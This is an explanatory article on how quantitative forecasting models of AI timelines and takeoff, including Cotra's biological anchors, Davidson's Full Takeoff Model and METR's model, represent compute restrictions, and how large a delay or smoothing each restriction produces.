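# Effects of compute restrictions in quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff

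## How forecasting models turn computing power into dates

Quantitative models of AI timelines use equations to forecast when AI will reach a specified level of ability, such as doing all the cognitive work that human professionals now do. Many also forecast takeoff, the transition from AI that automates part of that work to AI that far exceeds humans. Their central input is compute, the amount of calculation used to build or run AI. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in numbers of equivalent chips.

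Governments can count or withhold AI chips far more easily than they can withhold ideas, because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and proposals for wider limits range from licences for large training runs to an international freeze on new computing capacity. To estimate the effect of such a measure, a modeller runs a timelines model once with compute growing as usual and again with less compute, then compares the forecast dates.

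### What AI companies use compute for

An AI company divides its compute among four uses. Training runs produce the models. Researchers use experiments, which are usually smaller, to find out which ideas work before the company commits to an expensive run. Some compute runs AI systems that do research work, mostly writing code. The rest serves customers.

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at three companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the remaining money paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.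 Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

A chip shortage therefore affects much more than training, though a company has some choice about which uses to cut. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute stock slows, by giving training a larger share.

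### Effective compute

Better algorithms and better data let a company reach the same capability with less calculation. Forecasters fold this gain and the growth of hardware into one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × S

C is physical training compute, and S is software efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute yields with current methods relative to a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains S with a graph of capability against training compute. A software improvement shifts the whole curve left, and the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls is the gain in S. In an example from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson also splits C into dollars spent and FLOP per dollar, which is convenient for studying limits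 on spending.

Because E is a product, the growth rates of its parts add. Modellers usually measure this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. If C grows by 0.4 OOM a year and S by 0.7, E grows by 1.1.

To forecast a date, the modeller must specify how much E a given capability requires. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP, and AI able to perform a fifth of them would take 10^32. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements of how long a task current systems can complete to set the requirement for its Automated Coder milestone, AI that fully automates coding at an AI company. Other models have no single threshold. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, the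 automated fraction of AI research rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of E grows. In every version, the forecast date is when E passes the required amount.

S is much harder to measure than C. Epoch AI's best guess in the same essay is that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two also ignores the fact that some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scale. In one experiment cited in the essay, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. To the extent that software progress depends on scale in this way, limiting C also limits part of the measured growth in S.

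### The law of software progress

The simplest forecasts let S grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to compute. That is a poor way to study restrictions, because researchers need compute to find better software. Most of the later models use a law that economists developed for technological progress in general, usually with the name of Charles Jones attached. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI in its barest form:

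growth rate of S = X^λ × S^(−β)

up to a constant that sets the units. X is experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) is the gain from having more of it: with λ at 0.4, ten times the experiment compute makes software improve about 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) expresses how quickly further improvements get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. With β at 0.5, software that is already a hundred times better improves at a tenth of the rate for the same effort. METR's range for β is 0.3 to 1.

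Suppose X grows steadily. Software then settles into steady growth too, at the rate where the two terms offset each other. The first term rises at λ times the growth rate of X, the second falls at β times the growth rate of S, and setting them equal gives

growth of S = (λ/β) × growth of X

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of cumulative research input. Davidson estimated r at about 1.25 from historical spending on software research. At that value, 25% annual growth in cumulative spending produces about 31% annual growth in software efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.95 in an appendix. They also calculate that, at compute's current growth rate, software growth approaches its steady rate with a half-life of months, so they ignore the transition.

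If X stays frozen, nothing offsets the rising difficulty. Software keeps improving, but its growth rate decays according to

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t)

where g₀ is the continuous growth rate at the moment of the freeze and t the years since. Take software that was improving by 0.5 OOM a year, and β at 0.5. The growth rate halves in about 1.7 years and falls to a quarter after 5.2. The freeze has almost no effect on software in its first months and a large one later.

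This simple version leaves out researchers' labour. Whitfill and colleagues omit it because they assume that compute, not labour, is the bottleneck. METR includes it and accounts for help from AI. When AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the human staff concentrate on the rest, so their labour L counts as L/(1 − f), which is double L when half the tasks are automated. How much weight labour deserves is unsettled. METR gives it 12 to 35% of the combined exponent on labour and compute, while Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 67% for OpenAI when they add labour to their law. How far labour can make up for missing compute is also disputed.

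AI labour also creates a feedback loop, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress after the full automation of AI research accelerates if and only if r is greater than 1. When r is above 1, a doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency, so the next doubling comes sooner. This acceleration is a software intelligence explosion, and it needs no new hardware. It cannot happen under the compute-only law at any value of r, because better software adds nothing to X. Two modellers can therefore agree on r but disagree about what a freeze on chips would do.

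### Five ways to write a restriction into a model

Policies differ in which of these quantities they change. Most fit one of five forms.

| Restriction | Change in the equations | Nearest real policy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stop | C and X stay at their current amounts | A treaty freezing the world's stock of AI chips |
| Level cut | C and X fall at once by a stated factor | A treaty closing or dismantling data centres |
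| Spending ceiling | Dollars stop growing, FLOP per dollar does not | A tax or legal limit on AI investment |
| Smaller national share | C and X shrink in one country only | Export controls on chips |
| Cap on single training runs | C cannot pass a limit, X can still grow | A licensing threshold, or a treaty cap on run size |

A growth stop is the simplest to calculate and probably the hardest to achieve, since factories would have to stop adding to the stock altogether. For a level cut, the modeller must also decide whether it reduces the training compute a company has already accumulated or only the rate at which the company can use more.

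Compute still grows under a spending ceiling because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Even without any policy, Davidson's model caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model hosted by Epoch AI, compute accumulates through investment, and expanding it quickly carries extra costs. A spending ceiling would enter the model as a limit on that investment.

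Export controls don't change the leading country's equations, so they need not change the date of the world's first system with a given capability. Their direct effect is a lag between the leader and a follower reaching that capability. The model should also use each country's share of computing power after smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

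A licensing threshold typically applies to the final training run. These runs use only a small share of the research budget, so a cap on them can leave most research compute unrestricted, and S continues to rise while the cap is in place.

The effect of any compute restriction depends on how fast compute would have grown without it. That growth may slow anyway, and a policy that only forbids growth that would not have happened causes no delay. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, falling to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Epoch AI's projection of slower scaling adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute.

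### An example with four orders of magnitude

If effective compute (E) must rise by four OOMs before AI reaches some milestone, and compute and software each contribute 0.5 OOM a year, then E grows by one OOM a year and the milestone is four years away. The compute figure is realistic, since Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that global AI capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, or about 0.5 OOM a year. For software, METR assumes faster growth of five times a year, or 0.7 OOM.

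If compute is frozen and software keeps improving at its old pace of 0.5 OOMs a year, the four OOMs take eight years, four more than without the freeze. But software progress slows if experiment compute is frozen too. Equal growth of compute and software before the freeze implies r = 1, so λ and β are equal. The law then gives a wait of about 13 years if both are 0.1, and about 43 years if both are 0.3, the bottom of METR's range for β.

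The same arithmetic applies to the other forms. The table shows the years to the milestone, first with software growth held at 0.5 OOM and then with software following the law at λ = β = 0.3.

| Restriction | Software keeps its pace | Software follows the law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Level cut to a tenth, growth then continues | 5 | 5.8 |
| Spending ceiling, chips improve 0.17 OOM a year | 6 | 8.4 |
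| Cap on single runs at their current size | 8 | 8 |
| Growth stop | 8 | 43 |

The 43-year figure is not a forecast, because the calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers and AI doing research, either of which would shorten the wait, possibly by a great deal. The differences between the rows are more informative. A tenfold cut adds less than two years here if growth resumes afterwards, because the loss happens once while growth compounds. A growth stop removes nothing on the first day but eventually causes a much longer delay. The cap on single runs and the growth stop give identical results when the calculation leaves out software progress. They give very different results when it is included, because under the cap experiments keep expanding and software progress never slows.

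### Delay and smoothing

A compute restriction can push a milestone to a later date (delay) or make the takeoff last longer (smoothing), and it can do one without the other. Many people who favour limits on compute want smoothing at least as much as delay, since a longer takeoff gives governments and companies more time to react to systems that are already powerful.

Suppose takeoff begins halfway through the example's four OOMs, when E has risen by two, and ends when E has risen by all four. Software keeps improving at the same pace throughout.

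| Policy | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Compute frozen for the first two years only | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Compute frozen from the start of takeoff | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Compute frozen throughout | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |

The early, temporary freeze delays powerful AI by a year but does not lengthen takeoff. Freezing compute only once takeoff has begun leaves the arrival date of powerful AI unchanged but doubles the time from then to the end point. This also delays the end point, so any claim about delay has to specify which milestone it refers to.

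The temporary freeze has this simple effect only because compute resumes growing from where it stopped, at its old rate. If chips instead pile up unused during the freeze and all become available when it ends, E jumps, and takeoff can be shorter than with no policy.

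## Spending and chip prices in the biological-anchors forecast

Most compute-based forecasts of AI build on Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which she wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She pictured a model able to do almost every task a remote worker can do, especially in scientific research. Her method compares, year by year, the compute needed to train such a model with the compute the best-funded project could buy.

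### The compute required

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. There is no obvious single figure for the compute that "trained" the brain, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out, so she used six figures, called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of calculation one brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor is the amount all animal brains have performed in evolutionary history. Three other anchors assume an artificial neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain. They differ in horizon, which is how long an activity the network must work through to learn from one example. The horizon ranges from seconds in the short version to years in the long one. The genome anchor sets the network's size by the amount of information in human DNA.

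| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Total room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

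The distribution around each median is wide, and the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

### Spending, prices and algorithms

Three trends close the gap. The first is willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She took the Manhattan and Apollo projects as guides to that ceiling, and let GDP grow by 3% a year. One percent of US GDP was about $230 billion in the early 2020s, so spending would reach the ceiling around 2042. (Some accounts of the report give a doubling time of two and a half years, which would put the ceiling about five years later.)

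The second trend is the price of compute. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and assumed this amount would double every 2.5 years up to a maximum of 10^24 FLOP.

The third factor is algorithmic efficiency, with the halving times shown in the table. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She chose slower rates because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but can't yet do so for a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on this factor than on any other part of the model.

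The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's own median at the time was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, and would be easier to train than AI able to automate science in general.

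### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

The model has no policy variable, and Cotra said in the report that she had not tried to model outside events that might halt normal AI progress. But a government could change two of her three factors. A legal limit on AI investment lowers the spending ceiling, and an export control raises the price of compute for the country it targets.

Suppose a measure permanently makes compute ten times as expensive, and everything else follows the report. The affected country is then one order of magnitude (OOM) behind where it would have been, and it reaches each milestone only after higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms have made up the difference. Spending that doubles every two years contributes 0.15 OOMs a year, falling chip prices contribute 0.12, and algorithms that halve the compute requirement every two years contribute another 0.15.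 The total is 0.42 OOMs a year, so the delay is 1/0.42, or about 2.4 years.

| When the milestone would have come | Spending | Chip prices | Algorithms | Total OOMs a year | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020s | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.1 years |
| 2025 to about 2040 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 2.4 years |
| After spending reaches its ceiling | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 3.5 years |
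| After algorithms reach their limit too | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 | 7.5 years |

The first row shows why the same cut causes a shorter delay while spending is rising fast. At Cotra's 2020 price, GPT-3's compute was worth about $1 million, so a $1 billion run in 2025 implies a thousandfold rise in five years. With budgets growing at that rate, a project makes up a factor of ten in little more than a year. Once spending can rise only as fast as GDP, the project has to wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms. The delay depends on growth in the years just after the milestone would have come, whatever year the cut takes effect. A price rise in 2026 would delay a milestone due in 2032 by 2.4 years, and one due in 2050 by considerably more.

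The effects of a lower spending ceiling are timed differently. If a government reduced the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, spending would not reach the new limit until about 2035, so milestones due before then would arrive on time. Those due after 2042 would be delayed by the full amount.

Export controls raise a further difficulty because spending in the model does not respond to price. If a government is willing to spend up to 1% of GDP and its companies' largest training runs cost only a few billion dollars, it could pay ten times as much for chips and avoid any delay. The 2.4-year delay assumes that the government does not increase spending to offset the higher price.

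In her 2022 update, Cotra revised the price of compute in the opposite direction. She concluded that her figure for compute per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. By the arithmetic above, that correction alone brings a milestone due around 2050 forward by 3.5 to 7.5 years, depending on how much algorithms can still improve. She put it last in a list of reasons in rough order of importance, though her personal dates were never direct outputs of the model.

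All these delays depend on the growth rates, and forecasters' estimates of those rates differ by large factors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's values with those of forecasters with strong track records in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Their median forecasts were that spending would double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. With these rates and Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute required every two years, the delay rises from 2.4 years to 3.9.

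According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% or so she had expected. By the same accounting, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold cut in compute causes a delay of about one year.

### The Direct Approach model

In 2023 Epoch AI published an interactive model with the same structure as the biological-anchors forecast but without the biological anchors. It derives its compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relation between a language model's training compute and the accuracy of its predictions. Epoch's researchers used these laws to estimate how much compute a model would need before an expert judge could no longer tell its scientific writing from a human's, a method they call the Direct Approach. The estimate is a soft upper bound because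 someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. The researchers shifted the distribution of compute requirements downwards to allow for this.

Users could set the investment path themselves until March 2024, when Epoch disabled the controls on its website and left the code available. By default the largest training run costs $61 million in 2023, and spending grows by 146 to 246% a year, or roughly threefold. The ceiling is a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Spending bends towards the ceiling gradually:

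I = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is what spending would be on trend, L is the ceiling and I is the project's actual spending. When trend spending is half the ceiling, actual spending is already 21% below trend.

A spending limit would lower L, the model's ceiling on spending. The middle of Epoch's interval for L is about 0.14% of world product, or $165 billion. Spending that triples each year would reach that level around 2030, and would reach a ceiling a tenth as high around 2028. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, so even a severe limit would not affect most of the early arrival dates. It would matter more for later dates, where the probability already rises slowly, from 57% by 2030 to only 85% by 2050, partly because spending has by then stopped growing faster than the economy.

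Epoch set the price of a chip at $5,000, and an export control can be modeled as an increase in that price. As in Cotra's model, a tenfold price means a tenth of the compute per dollar. Oddly, a measure that halts improvement in chips, such as a ban on selling advanced manufacturing equipment, would raise compute per dollar about fourfold in its first year. This is because Epoch's researchers assumed that companies replace chips less often when new ones are not much better, so a chip lasts three years if chips improve by 30% a year and twelve if they stop improving. Compute per dollar is a chip's lifetime output divided by its price, so it rises with the chip's lifespan. This makes some economic sense, because a chip that stays current for longer costs less per year of use. But a developer who needs the compute this year can't use the chip's output from year ten, so the model understates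 how restrictive the ban would be for that developer.

### Software on a fixed schedule

In both models, algorithms improve as time passes, regardless of changes in the number of researchers or the amount of experiment compute. This is equivalent to setting λ and β to zero in the law of software progress and adding an eventual limit on improvement.

This makes the delays too short, as it did in the four-OOM example. If a government froze all compute at its current level, algorithmic progress in Cotra's model would still halve the compute requirement every two years, and each remaining order of magnitude would take 6.6 years instead of 2.4.

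The limits on algorithmic improvement have the opposite effect, and under a permanent freeze this effect is the larger one. By 2030 the largest run in Cotra's projection uses about 10^28 FLOP. If compute stayed at that level, the median requirement of the short-horizon network would never be met, because better software can lower it by at most two OOMs, to 10^29 FLOP. The same holds for every anchor in the table except the lifetime anchor. If a modeller added a stop in compute growth to this forecast, the result would mostly reflect Cotra's guesses about how much algorithms can improve, the part of the forecast to which she had given the least attention.

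Cotra listed the fixed trends among the things she would change. In her 2022 update, she proposed a model in which research progress depends on research investment and early AI systems do some of the research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which extends her biological-anchors model, includes both features.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used is no guide to how much an AI will need, because that depends on the method. In Cotra's table, the estimates for evolution and for learning within one lifetime differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which gives his argument some support. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that would make Cotra's calculation obsolete, and he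 expected AI sooner than she did.

If he is right about new methods, compute restrictions would cause much shorter delays than those given above. An idea that cut the compute requirement a thousandfold would outweigh a tenfold loss of chips, and the date would depend mainly on when someone had the idea. Defenders of the report replied that its framework already accounts for new ideas by lowering the requirement over time, though some agreed that Cotra had made it fall too slowly.

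Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method's purpose is to bound the date. If so, a restriction moves the bound, but the actual date may move by less or not at all.

The forecast's record since 2020 is mixed. No new paradigm had displaced deep learning by early 2026, and Astral Codex Ten counts that in Cotra's favour because most of the progress came from more compute, and effective compute proved a workable measure of the rest. Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) adds that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong.

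That last criticism affects the forecast dates more than the estimated effects of restrictions. The delay from a tenfold cut depends on how fast effective compute is growing when the milestone is expected, and the anchors affect the delay only by changing that date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the compute required and kept the rest of the framework.

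## Slower compute growth in the Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), research spending drives improvements in software and chips, and AI does a growing share of the research. A chip shortage can therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training, though AI labour can offset some of the slowdown.

Cotra forecast a date, but Davidson mainly wanted to know how long takeoff lasts. He measures it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough compute to run AI in place of all the workers concerned. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson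 calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary.

### Distance and speed

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four OOMs, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible, because the evidence conflicts. People with slightly larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and extrapolating from that gives a gap of two OOMs or less. The performance of successive language models suggests about five. The gap would be wider still if AI can learn some jobs from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for others.

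The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson expects investment to accelerate once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, a point he calls "wake up". The table gives his assumptions for the years after wake up, taken from the full *Takeoff speeds report*. It also gives the gain that each source of growth would produce in three years if AI did none of the research. The percentages are continuous rates, so 75% a year is slightly more than a doubling.

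| Source of growth | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run | Grows 75% a year, up to a limit of about 10% of all chips | 1.0 OOM |
| Number of AI chips | Grows 22% a year | 0.3 OOM |
| Computation per dollar | Hardware research spending grows 17% a year | 0.4 OOM |
| Software efficiency | Cumulative software research spending grows 25% a year | 0.4 OOM |

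Total growth is about 0.7 OOM a year. Elsewhere in the same documents, Davidson has the share of chips tripling each year, which would make the start of takeoff faster. Once the largest run uses as many of the world's chips as it can, growth slows to about 0.4 OOM a year. At these rates, crossing a gap of four OOMs takes about eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, still without help from AI, it takes twelve years.

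### Feedback from partial automation

At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts that into the percentage of tasks AI can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three production functions then give the output of the general economy, hardware research and software research. Better chips, better software and a richer economy make the next training run larger, and the cycle repeats.

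By the same reasoning as in METR's model, automating a fraction x of the tasks in a field multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further if AI workers are plentiful, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, the maximum multiplier is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64. Besides human and AI labour, hardware research needs laboratory equipment and software research needs experiment compute.

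This feedback shortens takeoff from twelve years to about five with Davidson's best-guess parameters. He also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn randomly from ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, and the median date of full automation was 2043. The random draws gave a shorter median than the best guess partly because Davidson rejected any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The draws also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

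### Parameters a restriction would change

The model has no setting for policy, and Davidson says his forecasts do not account for an unusually large effort to slow AI down. A government could still affect the quantities in the first three rows of the table directly, and the fourth indirectly through experiment compute.

A cap on single training runs limits the share of the world's chips that one run can use, which is the largest item in the table. In 2022 Davidson thought a developer could still increase that share by three or four OOMs. He expected the possible increase to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030, as training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips. A cap that prevents this smaller increase removes a quarter to a half of the growth needed to cross a four-OOM gap. Developers could partly get around the cap by letting a smaller model think for longer. Davidson estimates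 this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and perhaps more.

Limits on chip production lower the 22% growth rate. Davidson based that figure on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the expansion of munitions output in the Second World War and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. If the number of chips stopped growing, the loss over three years would be 0.3 orders of magnitude.

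Hardware progress responds more slowly to changes in research spending because it depends on cumulative spending, which includes decades of past work. Each doubling of that total has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, but the total changes slowly. If annual spending begins to grow by 17% a year instead of 5%, the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year. By the same arithmetic, freezing research budgets at the start of a three-year takeoff would reduce hardware progress by less than 0.1 OOM, compared with the full 0.4 OOM from halting all improvement in chips.

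Spending ceilings have little effect unless they are strict. The model's ceiling of 1% of world GDP rarely matters, because most simulations reach full automation before any developer spends that much on a training run. Davidson also assumes that after "wake up" the supply of chips depends on how fast factories can expand, since buyers would pay almost any price. Under this assumption, a moderate tax on compute would raise revenue without reducing the number of chips much.

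### What the published simulations show

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces takeoffspeeds.com, where users can change the model's parameters and rerun it. It lists four published analyses: the main set of random simulations, a second set with lower compute requirements, a study of which parameters matter most, and a comparison of several scenarios. Epoch presents none of them as a policy scenario.

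The study of parameters moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Davidson lists seven as the most important for the length of takeoff:

1. the compute required for AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the size of the gap
3. the progress lost when many researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
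6. how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back
7. how far longer thinking can replace training compute

The list does not include growth in spending, chip production or hardware research. Within the range Davidson considered plausible, slower compute growth therefore changes the length of takeoff less than the listed uncertainties do. This is only weak evidence about the effects of a freeze, because zero growth lies well outside what Davidson expected. He would be surprised if the number of chips grew by less than 10% a year in a world trying hard to make more of them.

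Davidson's comparison of his forecast with Cotra's is the closest thing to a test of how a spending limit would affect timelines. If full automation requires 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, his model predicts it in 2044, while Cotra's method gives 2050 for a somewhat easier milestone. He attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI and about two to faster growth in spending on training runs, while other factors work in the opposite direction. Holding spending to Cotra's slower path would therefore delay full automation by about two years. Doubling the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5, would bring it forward by about three years.

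Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried the website and found that most changes moved the date a little but didn't alter the shape of the curve, with progress still exploding near the end. He could prevent the explosion by changing a single parameter only if he assumed that additional researchers hardly speed up research or that unautomated tasks hold up almost everything. Davidson's "conservative" settings also prevented the explosion, but they change many parameters at once, so they don't isolate the effect of compute.

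### Crossing 3.5 orders of magnitude

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of the model, has a simpler calculation that is easy to adapt to a restriction. The median gap is about 3.5 OOMs. During takeoff, higher spending contributes 0.3 OOM a year, cheaper compute 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8. The first two rows below use the rates in the slides, and the others remove sources of growth one after another.

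| Case | Spending | Cheaper compute | Algorithms | Total OOMs a year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of the previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Davidson's guess for takeoff | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| No growth in spending | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| No growth in compute | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| No growth in compute, algorithms at their old rate | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 |

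Stopping growth in spending adds less than a year to takeoff. Stopping all compute growth adds 1.7 years, making takeoff about 60% longer. Takeoff keeps most of its speed because algorithms supply 0.8 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude of growth. They supply this much because Davidson expects AI research labour to double the rate of algorithmic improvement.

That doubling needs chips, both for the AI researchers and for their experiments. If a freeze prevented the doubling and algorithms only kept their old pace, takeoff would last almost nine years. Algorithms improve much more slowly in the written report. Human research alone improves software by 31% a year, or 0.13 OOM, so 3.5 OOMs would take 26 years on frozen chips. How much a freeze lengthens takeoff therefore depends mainly on how much research AI can do with existing chips.

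Davidson argues that even after a severe cut in compute, AI software could improve faster than it does now, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In his illustration, a developer trains fully capable AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computing capacity to run about 100 million AI researchers. He assumes that doubling software efficiency will by then take four million researcher-years, 100 times as much as when he wrote. The AI researchers could supply that in about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month. If a government then cut their compute to a tenth, ten million would remain, and the doubling would take about five months.

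The illustration's weak point is that it leaves out the compute needed for experiments. A hundred million researchers with ideas to test would need far more of it than today's researchers use. Davidson acknowledges that experiments, or the need to repeat training runs lasting months, might become the bottleneck. He still expects going from full automation to AI that far exceeds humans to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down.

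### Restrictions before takeoff

In all the cases in the last table, the restriction applies during takeoff, when it can only make takeoff longer. The effect of a restriction before takeoff depends on whether it limits the size of training runs or the number of chips.

In Davidson's fastest scenarios, the largest training run initially uses only a small part of the world's chips. One company or government could then buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and make the largest run a hundred times bigger. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, this expansion could cross it within about a year, without new factories or better algorithms. Takeoff can therefore be shorter when there is more room to expand at its start.

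This example assumes a gap of four OOMs, a combined contribution of 0.4 OOM a year from chips and algorithms, and a developer that can increase its share of chips tenfold every two years. Without a policy, one OOM of room remains when takeoff begins. The table compares this case with two restrictions, leaving out AI's help with research.

| Policy before takeoff | Room when takeoff begins | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
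|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 OOM | Year 0 | Year 7.5 | 7.5 years |
| Cap holds the largest run to a tenth of its normal size, then ends | 2 OOMs | Year 2.5 | Year 7.5 | 5 years |
| World has a tenth as many chips, and the developer takes ten times the share | None | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 years |

The cap delays the first very useful systems by 2.5 years but doesn't delay full automation. When the cap ends, the developer expands to the same share of the same chip stock it would have had without the cap, which is an example of compute overhang. The world therefore gets less time with moderately capable AI before the most capable AI arrives. Full automation would also come somewhat later in the full model, because useful AI would start helping with research later.

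With fewer chips in the world, the developer has to raise its share of them as far as it can to start takeoff on time. Further progress then has to come from new chips and better algorithms, so takeoff takes longer. A developer that could not raise its share would start takeoff later instead.

Davidson points out that, counter-intuitively, developers could rule out the fastest scenario by scaling up training runs early, before AI becomes very capable. He does not recommend this. Larger runs might show investors and governments sooner what AI can do, and the resulting rush of investment could bring the whole timeline forward by many years. A cap on early training runs might delay that rush. The model cannot show which effect is larger, because it sets investment by assumption and does not represent the incentives behind it.

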